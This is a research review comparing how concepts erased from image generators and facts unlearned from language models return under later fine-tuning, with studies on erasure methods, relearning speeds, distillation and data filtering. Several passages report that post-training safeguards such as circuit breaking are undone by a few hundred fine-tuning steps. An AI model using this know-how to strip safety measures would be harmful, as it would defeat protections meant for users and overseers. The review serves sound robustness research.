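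If Meta-Unlearning slows recovery, that would support the gradient account, because the method is designed to change little besides the gradients. It would not show whether the flattened slope or the opposed gradients were responsible, since either could slow recovery. Setting $\zeta=0$ removes the opposed gradients and keeps the flat slope, so comparing models trained with and without this change under harmless training would help separate the two effects. No term in the objective requires the network to lose the concept's features, so a model could train for thousands of steps without relearning to draw a golf ball even if its weights still held everything needed to draw one.

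## Why do objects and styles return at different speeds?

In models erased with ESD, golf balls return sooner than Van Gogh's style. Aladawi and colleagues found this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a ten-stage curriculum and the same double threshold as in the earlier golf ball test, which requires a classifier rate of at least 30% as well as a high enough CLIP score. The table gives the first checkpoint that met both conditions and the classifier's highest rate during the further training:

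| Erasure method | Golf ball returns at | Highest rate | Van Gogh returns at | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | checkpoint 1 | 75% | checkpoint 6 | 71% |
| ESD-x | checkpoint 4 | 55% | never | 19% |
| Receler | never | 20% | never | 0% |
| UCE | erasure failed | 95% | never | 24% |

The paper equates checkpoint 1 with 50 pictures in one place but elsewhere numbers the ten checkpoints from 0, so the picture counts may be off by one stage. It also calls the new pictures unrelated, although the first ones are related to the erased concepts. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, whose design Aladawi and colleagues follow, the golf ball sequence begins with golf clubs and golf tees, and the Van Gogh sequence begins with expressive landscapes, Fauvism and Impressionism.

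### Compact and distributed storage

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the faster return of objects to how the network stores each concept. In their account, an object is stored in a fairly small set of weights in the higher layers, so a few changes can bring it back. A style is stored as correlations across many layers, and early training doesn't provide enough gradient to reactivate them all together.

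For the claim about style, they cite Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), who transferred the style of a painting to a photograph by matching correlations between features. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in one layer, the correlations are

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

The Gram matrix $G$ sums the products of pairs of feature activations over all positions in an image. It therefore records which features occur together, such as yellow with curved strokes, but not where they occur. Matching $G$ at several layers reproduces the style. But $G$ describes a picture using an image classifier's features, so it doesn't show which weights in a diffusion model produce that picture.

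Storing a concept across many weights doesn't necessarily make recovery slow, either. Suppose a concept's output $y$ is the sum of $n$ weights that all start at 0, and training has to bring it to 1. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac12(1-y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.01, each step of gradient descent closes a share $0.01n$ of the remaining gap. After ten steps, the output has recovered about 10% with one weight and about 89% with 20 weights. The distributed concept returns faster here because gradient descent moves all the weights at once.

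The hypothesis works better if every part has to be in place before the concept appears. Suppose the output is instead the product of the weights, each starting at 0.3. A single weight moves by 0.007 in the first step, but four weights move by only 0.0003 each, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other three weights. It is unclear whether styles behave like this, since a classifier might recognise a Van Gogh from its swirling brushstrokes even if the colours are wrong.

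*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* provides some independent evidence on where concepts are stored. Its method, CeFlune, selected six of the model's 264 linear layers as responsive to the parachute and six as responsive to the church, which at first suggests that each object is stored in a small part of the model.

The paper also compares the layers selected for 40 concepts in seven categories. It measures the overlap between two concepts by dividing the number of layers they share by the total number of distinct layers they use. The layers for different buildings overlap heavily. Some pairs from different categories reach 0.71, the overlap between two sets of six layers that share five. Layers that respond to such different concepts are unlikely to store only one object. The paper doesn't compare objects with styles as groups, so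 it can't show that styles use more layers.

Erasing a concept by editing one location also does not prove that the model stores the concept there. Across six concepts, editing the selected layers left 97% of images without the concept, but editing the same number of random layers still left 67% without it. In the original model, 14% of images lacked the concept.

Pruning is a rougher test of the hypothesis, since zeroing a few weights should remove a compact concept more easily than a distributed one. ConceptPrune zeroes about a million weights to remove the parachute, less than 0.1% of the model. In the CeFlune paper, it removed tenches (a kind of fish) from 100% of images, garbage trucks from 99.5%, parachutes from 93.5%, churches from 76% and Van Gogh's style from 74.5%. Van Gogh's style had the lowest removal rate, as the hypothesis predicts, but the rate for churches was only 1.5 points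 higher. Detection was also more lenient for styles, which counted as present if they were among the detector's top ten guesses, while an object had to be the top guess.

### The order is not the same everywhere

*The Illusion of Unlearning* tested the same two concepts earlier on the same base model. After ESD-u, the golf ball returned after four training concepts and Van Gogh after five. After SalUn, Van Gogh returned after one and the golf ball after three. This reversal suggests that the speed of return doesn't depend only on how the original model stored the concepts, but also on the erasure method.

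Even the ESD-u difference is small. After four concepts, the classifier found golf balls in 34% of images and Van Gogh's style in 29%. Each figure comes from 100 images, so the concept counted as returned and the one counted as not returned differ by only five images.

The UCE results are also reversed between the two studies. George and colleagues' UCE model drew golf balls in 1% of images and Van Gogh's style in 31% before any further training. In the later study, the figures were 80% for golf balls and 11% for Van Gogh's style. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the settings and the format of the text embeddings explain the reversal. A difference between two concepts can come from how one group configured the erasure. The later study also tested only two concepts on one base model, so it can't separate the effect of being a style from the other differences between Van Gogh's style and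 golf balls.

### Hardening an erased model

Projected gradient unlearning (PGU) offers another way to investigate how concepts return. Aladawi and colleagues adapted it from image classification as an extra step after erasure. It starts from a list of retained concepts, such as ping-pong balls and pearls for the golf ball, and records the inputs $r$ that each layer receives while the model denoises under those prompts. From these it computes

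$$C=\sum_i r_ir_i^T,\qquad P=MM^T$$

where the columns of $M$ are the leading eigenvectors of $C$, enough of them to account for a share $\gamma$ of the total variance. $P$ projects onto the directions that the retained concepts use most. For an ESD model, PGU then continues the ESD training for 100 steps, a tenth of the original recipe, but replaces each layer's gradient $G$ with $G(I-P)$.

For example, in a layer with two inputs where ping-pong balls activate only the first, projection turns an ESD gradient of $(0.4,\,0.3)$ into $(0,\,0.3)$. The update leaves the output for ping-pong balls unchanged and steers the output away from golf balls through the second input. The paper's claim that outputs for retained concepts stay exactly the same holds only for inputs that lie entirely within the kept directions. At $\gamma=0.7$, 30% of the variance lies outside those directions.

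PGU's algorithm projects only the 100 hardening steps. Anyone can then fine-tune the model with ordinary gradients, so any protection has to be indirect. Aladawi and colleagues describe PGU as restricting this later fine-tuning to directions that can't restore the concept, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

One possible mechanism follows from the form of the gradient. For a linear layer, a training picture with input $r$ and output error $\delta$ gives the gradient $\delta r^T$. Write the total change from hardening as $A(I-P)$. The overlap between that change and a later step of size $\eta$ is

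$$-\eta\,\delta^TA(I-P)\,r$$

This is zero when $r$ lies in the kept directions. In the example, training on pictures that activate only the first input does not change the second weight, where the hardening is. Hardening should therefore last best when the new pictures use the same features as the retained concepts.

For UCE and Receler, PGU trains on the retained prompts, so the projection removes most of the gradient, and would remove all of it if $P$ covered every input. That may be why hardening changed these models so little. Receler's peak for the golf ball rose from 20% to 25%, and its peak for Van Gogh stayed at 0%. UCE's peak for Van Gogh fell from 24% to 14%.

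For the ESD models, the table gives the checkpoint at which the concept returned:

| Model | Retained concepts | No PGU | $\gamma=0.3$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.7$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | other styles | 6 | 8 | never | never | 8 |
| ESD-u, golf ball | sports balls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ESD-u, golf ball | lookalikes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ESD-x, golf ball | either set | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

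The sports balls include tennis balls, soccer balls and basketballs. The lookalikes are small, smooth or white, such as ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. The lookalikes delayed the return more than the sports balls did at every value of $\gamma$. This supports the idea that a concept returns more through features it shares with things that look like it than through things of the same category. The two sets overlap, though, since ping-pong is a sport and a soccer ball is round. Comparing pearls and eggs with golf bags and flags would be a clearer test.

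This result doesn't obviously follow from the gradient argument. If the new pictures resembled those in the earlier curriculum, which included tennis balls and soccer balls, the sports balls should have protected the model at least as well. Some of the benefit may also come from the 100 extra steps of erasure. Running the same steps without projection would show how much.

Van Gogh's "complete protection" at $\gamma=0.7$ held by a small margin. The rate rose from about 5% before fine-tuning to a peak of 28.6%, just below the threshold for a return. With Meta-Unlearning, the defence that rehearses relearning, it peaked at 35.2%, and the style counted as having returned at checkpoint 7. If each figure came from 100 images, this 6.6-point gap could easily be chance. Meta-Unlearning did better on the golf ball, where the rate peaked at 22.5% with no return, compared with 40% for PGU.

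Aladawi and colleagues link this reversal to how the model stores each concept. They argue that a style can return by many routes, which a broad projection covers, while an object can return by a few predictable ones, which can be anticipated through rehearsal. They also explain why a moderate $\gamma$ worked best for the style and a high one for the object, but one could just as well have predicted that a widely distributed concept would need more directions protected. Both explanations were devised after the results were known, and results from two concepts aren't enough to choose between them.

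The golf ball erased with ESD-x returned at checkpoint 4 with every PGU setting, and also without PGU. The paper calls this a fundamental architectural limit, but PGU may have had no effect on the model, or something in the pictures for that stage may bring the ball back. Running the stages in a different order would show whether the return follows the pictures or the amount of training.

### Is a broken prompt link easy or hard to repair?

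ESD-x changes only cross-attention, and its erasure outlasted ESD-u's for both concepts. This conflicts with the account by Polowczyk and colleagues, in which blocking access to a concept produces short-term forgetting. Their own nudity results don't fit that account well either, since nudity recovered much less after UCE, which edits the link between prompt and concept, than after ESD. Aladawi and colleagues give conflicting explanations. They say that the link is hard to restore when explaining why Van Gogh's style stayed erased, but that fine-tuning "needs only to restore this mapping" when explaining why the golf ball returned.

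The training data may account for part of the conflict. This is an inference, which neither study tested. Training on a caption with token vectors $c_j$ changes the key matrix $W_k$ by $-\eta\sum_j\delta_jc_j^T$, where $\delta_j$ is the error in the key for token $j$. The key for the erased word's vector $c$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta(W_kc)=-\eta\sum_j\delta_j\,(c_j^Tc)$$

A caption that names the concept contains $c$ itself and changes its key directly. Other captions change that key only to the extent that their vectors resemble $c$. If $c$ and another caption's vector both had length 1 and their dot product were 0.1, repair with that caption would take about ten times as many steps as with one that names the concept, assuming the errors were the same. MemoRa's captions name the erased concept, while the curriculum's instructions for writing prompts forbid mentioning it.

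The same reasoning might explain why the golf ball returned after ESD-x and Van Gogh didn't. Prompts about golf tees and tennis balls naturally contain "golf" and "ball", while prompts about Fauvism don't need to contain "Van" or "Gogh". The apparent difference between objects and styles could then be partly due to objects having common words for names. Erasing an object with an unusual name and a style described in everyday words would separate the effect of wording from the effect of concept type.

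Some results support the inference. In the experiment on CeFlune, the share of images from UCE's Van Gogh model that showed the style rose from 56.5% to at least 81.5% after 100 steps of training on Van Gogh pictures. In the PGU study, a different UCE model never exceeded 24% after training on other styles. Suriyakumar and colleagues also fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers of their UCE celebrity model, which are the layers UCE had edited. The celebrities returned about as rarely as they did after training all the weights. A lack of relevant signal can explain this, but a lack of access can't, because training could change the edited layers directly.

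The main problem for this explanation is that celebrities ESD had erased, mostly through cross-attention, came back after training on other celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues also varied which weights ESD edited when erasing one celebrity or Iron Man. Editing all the weights was only slightly better at preventing a return than editing cross-attention alone, so they did not find the large advantage that ESD-x had over ESD-u with golf balls.

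ESD may break the link differently because, unlike UCE, it doesn't hold the outputs for preserved names in place. By the same formula, its training steps also alter the keys for similar vectors, including other people's names. Later training on those names could then repair part of the damage they share with the erased name. This could be tested by measuring how far each method moves the keys for names other than the erased one.

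### Other possible predictors

Return speed varies more among objects than between the golf ball and Van Gogh. In George and colleagues' tests of ESD, the dog returned after training on two concepts and Pikachu after eight. After four, the classifier found dogs in 91% of images and Pikachu in 22%. Closeness to the concepts in the new training data might explain the gap, since a dog shares fur, ears and legs with many other animals and Pikachu has few lookalikes. The dog was also erased less completely, as dogs still appeared in 18% of images before the new training and Pikachu in none.

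Frequency in the original training data may also explain the difference in speed, since dogs presumably appear in far more captions than Pikachu does. Comparing only these two concepts can't separate the effect of frequency from that of similarity. Doing so would require erasing dozens of concepts to about the same level, counting how often each appears in the training captions, and measuring its visual similarity to the new pictures.

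A study of return speeds should compare whole recovery curves, because return points can mislead. Under the same rule, which set thresholds for both classifier recognition and CLIP score, Lionel Messi returned after three concepts and Angelina Jolie only after ten. Yet after four concepts, the classifier recognised Messi in 52% of images and Jolie in 56%. Jolie returned later because her CLIP score had to reach 0.32, while his had to reach only 0.29.

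## Do language models show the same two speeds?

A language model can lose a behaviour faster than it loses the knowledge behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write sequences in an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that never used half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but they could still interpret sequences containing those rules long afterwards.

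These are speeds of forgetting, but the labels "short-term" and "long-term" depend on the speed of recovery. To connect the two, Luo and colleagues stopped the fine-tuning at different points, trained the models on the full grammar again, and measured how quickly the missing rules returned.

### A grammar with known parts

The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) generates artificial languages at random. Each sequence starts from one symbol at the top, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on down to the bottom row, which is the text. Every symbol has several possible expansions, called synonyms. No two symbols share an expansion, so each sequence has only one possible tree.

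Here is an invented grammar with two levels and two synonyms per symbol:

| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| X (top) | P Q | P P |
| Y (top) | Q P | Q Q |
| P | a b | b a |
| Q | a a | b b |

With all the rules, P Q can become "abaa", "abbb", "baaa" or "babb". After the deletion, X always produces "abaa" and Y always produces "aaab".

The main experiment used 24 symbols, four levels and six synonyms per symbol, which allow about 11 trillion sequences of 16 tokens. Deleting half of each symbol's rules leaves about 344 million sequences. A transformer with 12.6 million parameters was trained on the full grammar for a million steps, then on the reduced one for up to ten million. The fine-tuning left the deleted rules out of the data but did not penalise them directly.

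The generation probe measures the share of expansions that use a deleted rule in 8,192 sequences generated by the model. Before fine-tuning, this share is about 50%.

The representation probe swaps one kept rule in a sequence for a deleted synonym and compares the model's internal activations before and after the swap. In the small grammar, "aba" and "baa" both begin with P. Under the kept rules, Q has to follow, so the last letter should be "a" in both cases. After "aaa", which begins with Q, it should be "b". A model that still treats "ba" as a form of P should therefore have similar activations for "aba" and "baa". The probe measures this as

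$$q=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\left[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\right]$$

where $x'$ is the sequence after the swap, $\hat h$ is the standardised vector of $d$ activations, and a value near 1 means that the swap makes almost no difference. As a baseline, Luo and colleagues also replaced the symbol itself with a different one. If $q$ falls to that baseline, the model no longer treats the deleted rule as a synonym.

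### Fast suppression and slow drift

Use of the deleted rules fell from 50% to nearly zero at every level while $q$ stayed close to 1, and $q$ began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. At about the same time as $q$ began to fall, the model became worse at predicting the end of a sequence whose earlier part used deleted rules.

Luo and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned model with the first half of a sequence from the full grammar. The model could usually interpret the deleted rules in the prompt, but it wrote nearly all of the second half with the rules that had been kept. Knowledge can therefore survive in a model even when a prompt full of relevant examples does not bring the behaviour back.

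Low-level rules disappeared from the output before high-level ones. The time to suppress a rule was roughly proportional to $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $\ell$ is the rule's level and $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of synonyms left per symbol. With three synonyms left, top-level rules take about $3^{1.5}=5.2$ times as long to suppress as bottom-level ones.

Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first training step, which depends on how much the deletion changes the next token's probabilities. At the lowest level, the deletion reduces six possible successors, each with probability 1/6, to three, each with probability 1/3. A high-level rule affects the next token only through several random choices, which dilute the change. They acknowledge that this argument is justified only at the lowest level and that they can't yet explain why the formula also fits the higher levels.

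The two speeds also depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Adam, the optimiser used here, rescales its updates so that each one moves a weight by roughly $\eta$, however large or small the gradient is. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their signs are random, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is only $\eta\sqrt t$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $D$ is therefore

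$$t_{\text{directed}}=\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}=\left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Suppose that a weight has to move by 0.01:

| Learning rate | Steps with a constant direction | Steps with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 40,000 |

Halving the learning rate $\eta$ doubles the time it takes to suppress the behaviour and quadruples the time it takes to lose the representations. Luo and colleagues tested learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. When they rescaled time by $\eta$, the suppression curves lined up, and when they rescaled it by $\eta^2$, the representation curves did. This suggests that a steady gradient suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated noise from the random choice of training examples erodes the representations. Training keeps correcting damage to the kept rules but provides no signal to repair the deleted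 ones.

The representations might still have eroded because training kept pushing down the deleted rules. To check this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any token whose score was already far below the best one. Suppression then levelled off at a small rate, but $q$ fell on the same schedule as before.

Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed the loss of representations without changing suppression, and a strong enough pull prevented that loss for the whole run. Strong weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, made the loss happen sooner.

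### Relearning compared with learning from scratch

For the relearning test, Luo and colleagues took models from different stages of fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until the use of deleted rules at each level was back to 45%, and compared this with the same architecture trained from random weights:

| Rule level | Between the two timescales | At the latest start, after representational loss |
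|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | faster than from scratch | faster |
| 3 | faster | slower |
| 2 | faster | slower |
| 1 (bottom) | slower | slower |

Between the two timescales, the advantage was larger at higher levels. The bottom level is an exception because a new model learns its rules in very few steps, while a fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression.

Relearning also slowed down before the representations had changed much. Longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable, and reversing this took more training. The same obstruction could explain why the digit models in *UNO* regained the digit 1 more slowly than a model that had never seen it. The obstruction is easier to recognise in the grammar because the representation probe shows that the knowledge is still there.

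The relearning result comes from a single run. The comparison also favors the fine-tuned models, because the baseline is a network with random weights that has to learn the kept rules as well. That may be why the top level still had an advantage at the end. A fairer comparison would use the retrained reference, here a model trained only on the kept rules.

In the bilingual experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. To measure whether it still represented French sentences, they compared its activations for each sentence with those for the same words in shuffled order. The two started to look alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing its representation of what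 the sentences meant.

They then trained the fine-tuned models on both languages again. Models that had been fine-tuned on English for 100 steps recovered French almost immediately, while those fine-tuned for 1,000 steps or more recovered it much more slowly, at nearly the speed of a model trained only on English. Matching that speed is better evidence of loss than slow recovery alone, and the activation measurements also indicate that these models had lost most of their French.

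The results were similar after fine-tuning on French alone, and with English and Turkish, which share much less grammar and vocabulary. But the experiment did not vary the learning rate, so nobody knows whether noise causes the slow loss in natural language too. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, since it would take about 170,000 steps to have its full effect at the settings used, and runs without it gave similar results.

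The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code with a single style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases".

### When unlearning is reversible

Unlearning methods differ from this kind of fine-tuning because they train directly against the unwanted material. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) sort the results into four groups, based on whether the knowledge returns after relearning and whether the method also damaged the rest of the model. They call such damage catastrophic.

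Their clearest example uses gradient ascent on Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters. They applied 100 unlearning requests in a row, then briefly trained the model on all the forgotten material. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on that material and 65.5% on the retained data.

| Learning rate | Accuracy on forgotten material, before → after relearning | Accuracy on retained data, before → after | Drift before relearning |
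|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 |

Judging by accuracy, all three models look ruined before relearning, yet two of them recover completely. Drift, also measured before relearning, does separate the third model from the other two. It is the average shift in each layer's activations along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most.

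The table can't show whether random drift or steady pressure ruined the third model, because both grow in proportion to the learning rate when the number of steps is fixed. The number of requests also matters. At the highest rate but with only six requests, accuracy on the forgotten material rose from 36.3% to 70.5% after relearning.

The third model also resembles the heavily damaged image models, which were slow to regain the ability to draw nudity partly because they could hardly draw anything. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, the model kept improving on the retained rules while it lost the deleted ones.

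Xu and colleagues found no lasting, targeted forgetting in their main experiments, where retraining on as little as 10% of the forgotten material restored performance. They came closest when they unlearned by updating only the most influential weights and then trained the model on half of the retained data. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 37.8% after unlearning and recovered only to 46.9% after the further training. They call this "seemingly irreversible" because they did not test retraining on the forgotten material itself. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on the retained data by nearly ten points, so the term "non-catastrophic" understates the damage.

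Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, made Mistral-7B worse at Python questions so that it could play a beginner whom students would teach. Retraining restored some of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap was larger when more had been unlearned. The study had no comparison model that had never learned Python, so it is unclear what that gap means.

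### Why the form of a sentence matters

In language models, the counterpart of concept resurgence is called benign relearning. An earlier benchmark paper, BLUR, concluded that new training data restores more of the erased material the closer it is to that material in topic. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this. BLUR's training sets differed in size, so the sets closest in topic could also receive more training steps. Their advantage largely disappeared when all sets received the same number of steps and each was scored by its best result at any step. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

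The paper's main experiment uses TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers made a model forget ten of them, then tried to make it recall their full names by training it on two kinds of data. One set had questions about other details of the forgotten authors, such as their birthplaces and occupations. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions.

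To measure how similar two sentences are in form, the paper counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Turning "golf ball" into "golf tee" takes four edits and the longer phrase has nine characters, so the similarity is 0.56. The questions about other authors' names scored 0.45 against the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the forgotten authors.

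Training on questions about other authors restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors, with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, it brought names back within a few training steps, while training on questions about the forgotten authors brought back none, even though those questions often contain the names. The questions about other authors don't contain them, so the model must have retained the names. The new training seems to have restored its tendency to answer that form of question with a name.

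The paper's remedy is to paraphrase the questions in many ways before unlearning, so that the model doesn't just learn to avoid one wording. This made benign relearning less effective and reduced the damage to other abilities.

This gives some support to the idea that, in image models, shared words in captions help a broken prompt link recover. But character edits don't test the effect of pictures, and a captioned picture can restore a concept through the objects it shows as well as through the caption's wording. Testing the two separately would require training on the same pictures with different captions.

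### The same outputs, but different relearning speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that an unlearned model can answer almost exactly like the retrained reference and still hold hidden knowledge. They trained one model on English and Korean and a reference on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models' outputs almost matched.

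When both were trained on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference did. But a new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the reference's speed. A second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, had the same result. Models that behave almost identically can therefore relearn at very different speeds, depending on what their weights held earlier.

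This suggests a practical method called distillation, which trains a new model to copy the outputs of an unlearned one. The new model learns the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. With three unlearning methods, distillation made the forgotten skills harder to relearn, in some cases almost as hard as for the reference.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, begins with the unlearned weights $\theta$ and mixes in random noise $N$:

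$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

UNDO damages the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then restores the wanted behaviour. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

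UNDO looks like a deliberate version of the slow drift in the grammar experiment. In both cases, noise disturbs all the knowledge in the weights, and training repairs only the part still needed to fit the data. Lee and colleagues do not make this comparison, and UNDO adds the noise all at once instead of over millions of steps.

The results were less impressive on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO made relearning harder but lowered a general knowledge score by about 4.9%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

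### Models that never learned the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built something close to a retrained reference at a larger scale. They filtered out text on potentially dangerous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The stricter of their filters removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo existing safeguards that developers add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of the subject unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations for unwanted text.

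The filtered models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model can therefore use supplied information about a subject it never learned, which adds to the doubts about probes such as textual inversion.

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target material, but only 44% of what it removed was target material. Developers can instead confine the unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during training and remove those weights later.

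However, a field of biology involves many separate facts, while an image generator might learn a single new object quickly. The gap between hidden and absent knowledge could therefore be much smaller for parachutes than these results suggest.

### What might hold for image models

The result most likely to carry over to image generators is that a model can match the retrained reference's outputs and still relearn the erased concept faster than the reference does, because the argument doesn't depend on text. Researchers could test this by training an ordinary generator to copy the noise predictions of the small CIFAR-10 generator that Fan and colleagues trained without airplanes, then comparing how quickly the two learn to draw airplanes.

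The grammar result is harder to transfer because ordinary fine-tuning differs from erasure. Continued training on the kept rules never brought back the deleted ones, whereas training on fish and flowers brought back the erased concept of cars, probably by repairing damage from the erasure. Unrelated training undid circuit breaking, which also suppresses knowledge directly, in much the same way.

If the learning-rate scaling held for image models, it would affect comparisons between papers. The original ESD recipe uses 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the version in *Continual Concept Erasure* uses 200 steps at 0.0001. Progress towards suppression would scale with $\eta t$, which is twice as large in the second recipe, and progress towards representational loss would scale with $\eta^2t$, which is 20 times as large. Two models could therefore look equally well erased but differ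 in how much knowledge they retain. This assumes that random drift erodes the features, even though ESD's loss targets the concept directly.

The scaling can't apply to UCE, which calculates its edit in one step. It also doesn't apply to the original weights under SPM, because those stay frozen however long the adapters train.

A grammar also differs from a set of images in how its parts overlap. No pair of symbols in the RHM belongs to two parents, so once a rule is removed from the data, nothing else in the data trains the model on exactly that pair. But when parachutes are removed from a set of images, pictures of tents and kites still contain fabric and cords. Training on them could preserve most of what the model needs for a parachute, however long the fine-tuning lasts. The model might forget only the particular arrangement of canopy, cords and person, which it could still relearn quickly.

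Luo and colleagues note that earlier work has already trained diffusion models on the RHM, so an experiment could combine the two settings. Deleting rules from such a model would show whether the two timescales also appear when a network generates by removing noise. Replacing rules with new ones would be closer to training towards a surrogate. Luo and colleagues replaced rules in their transformers and tracked how the models adapted, but did not measure how quickly the old rules could return.
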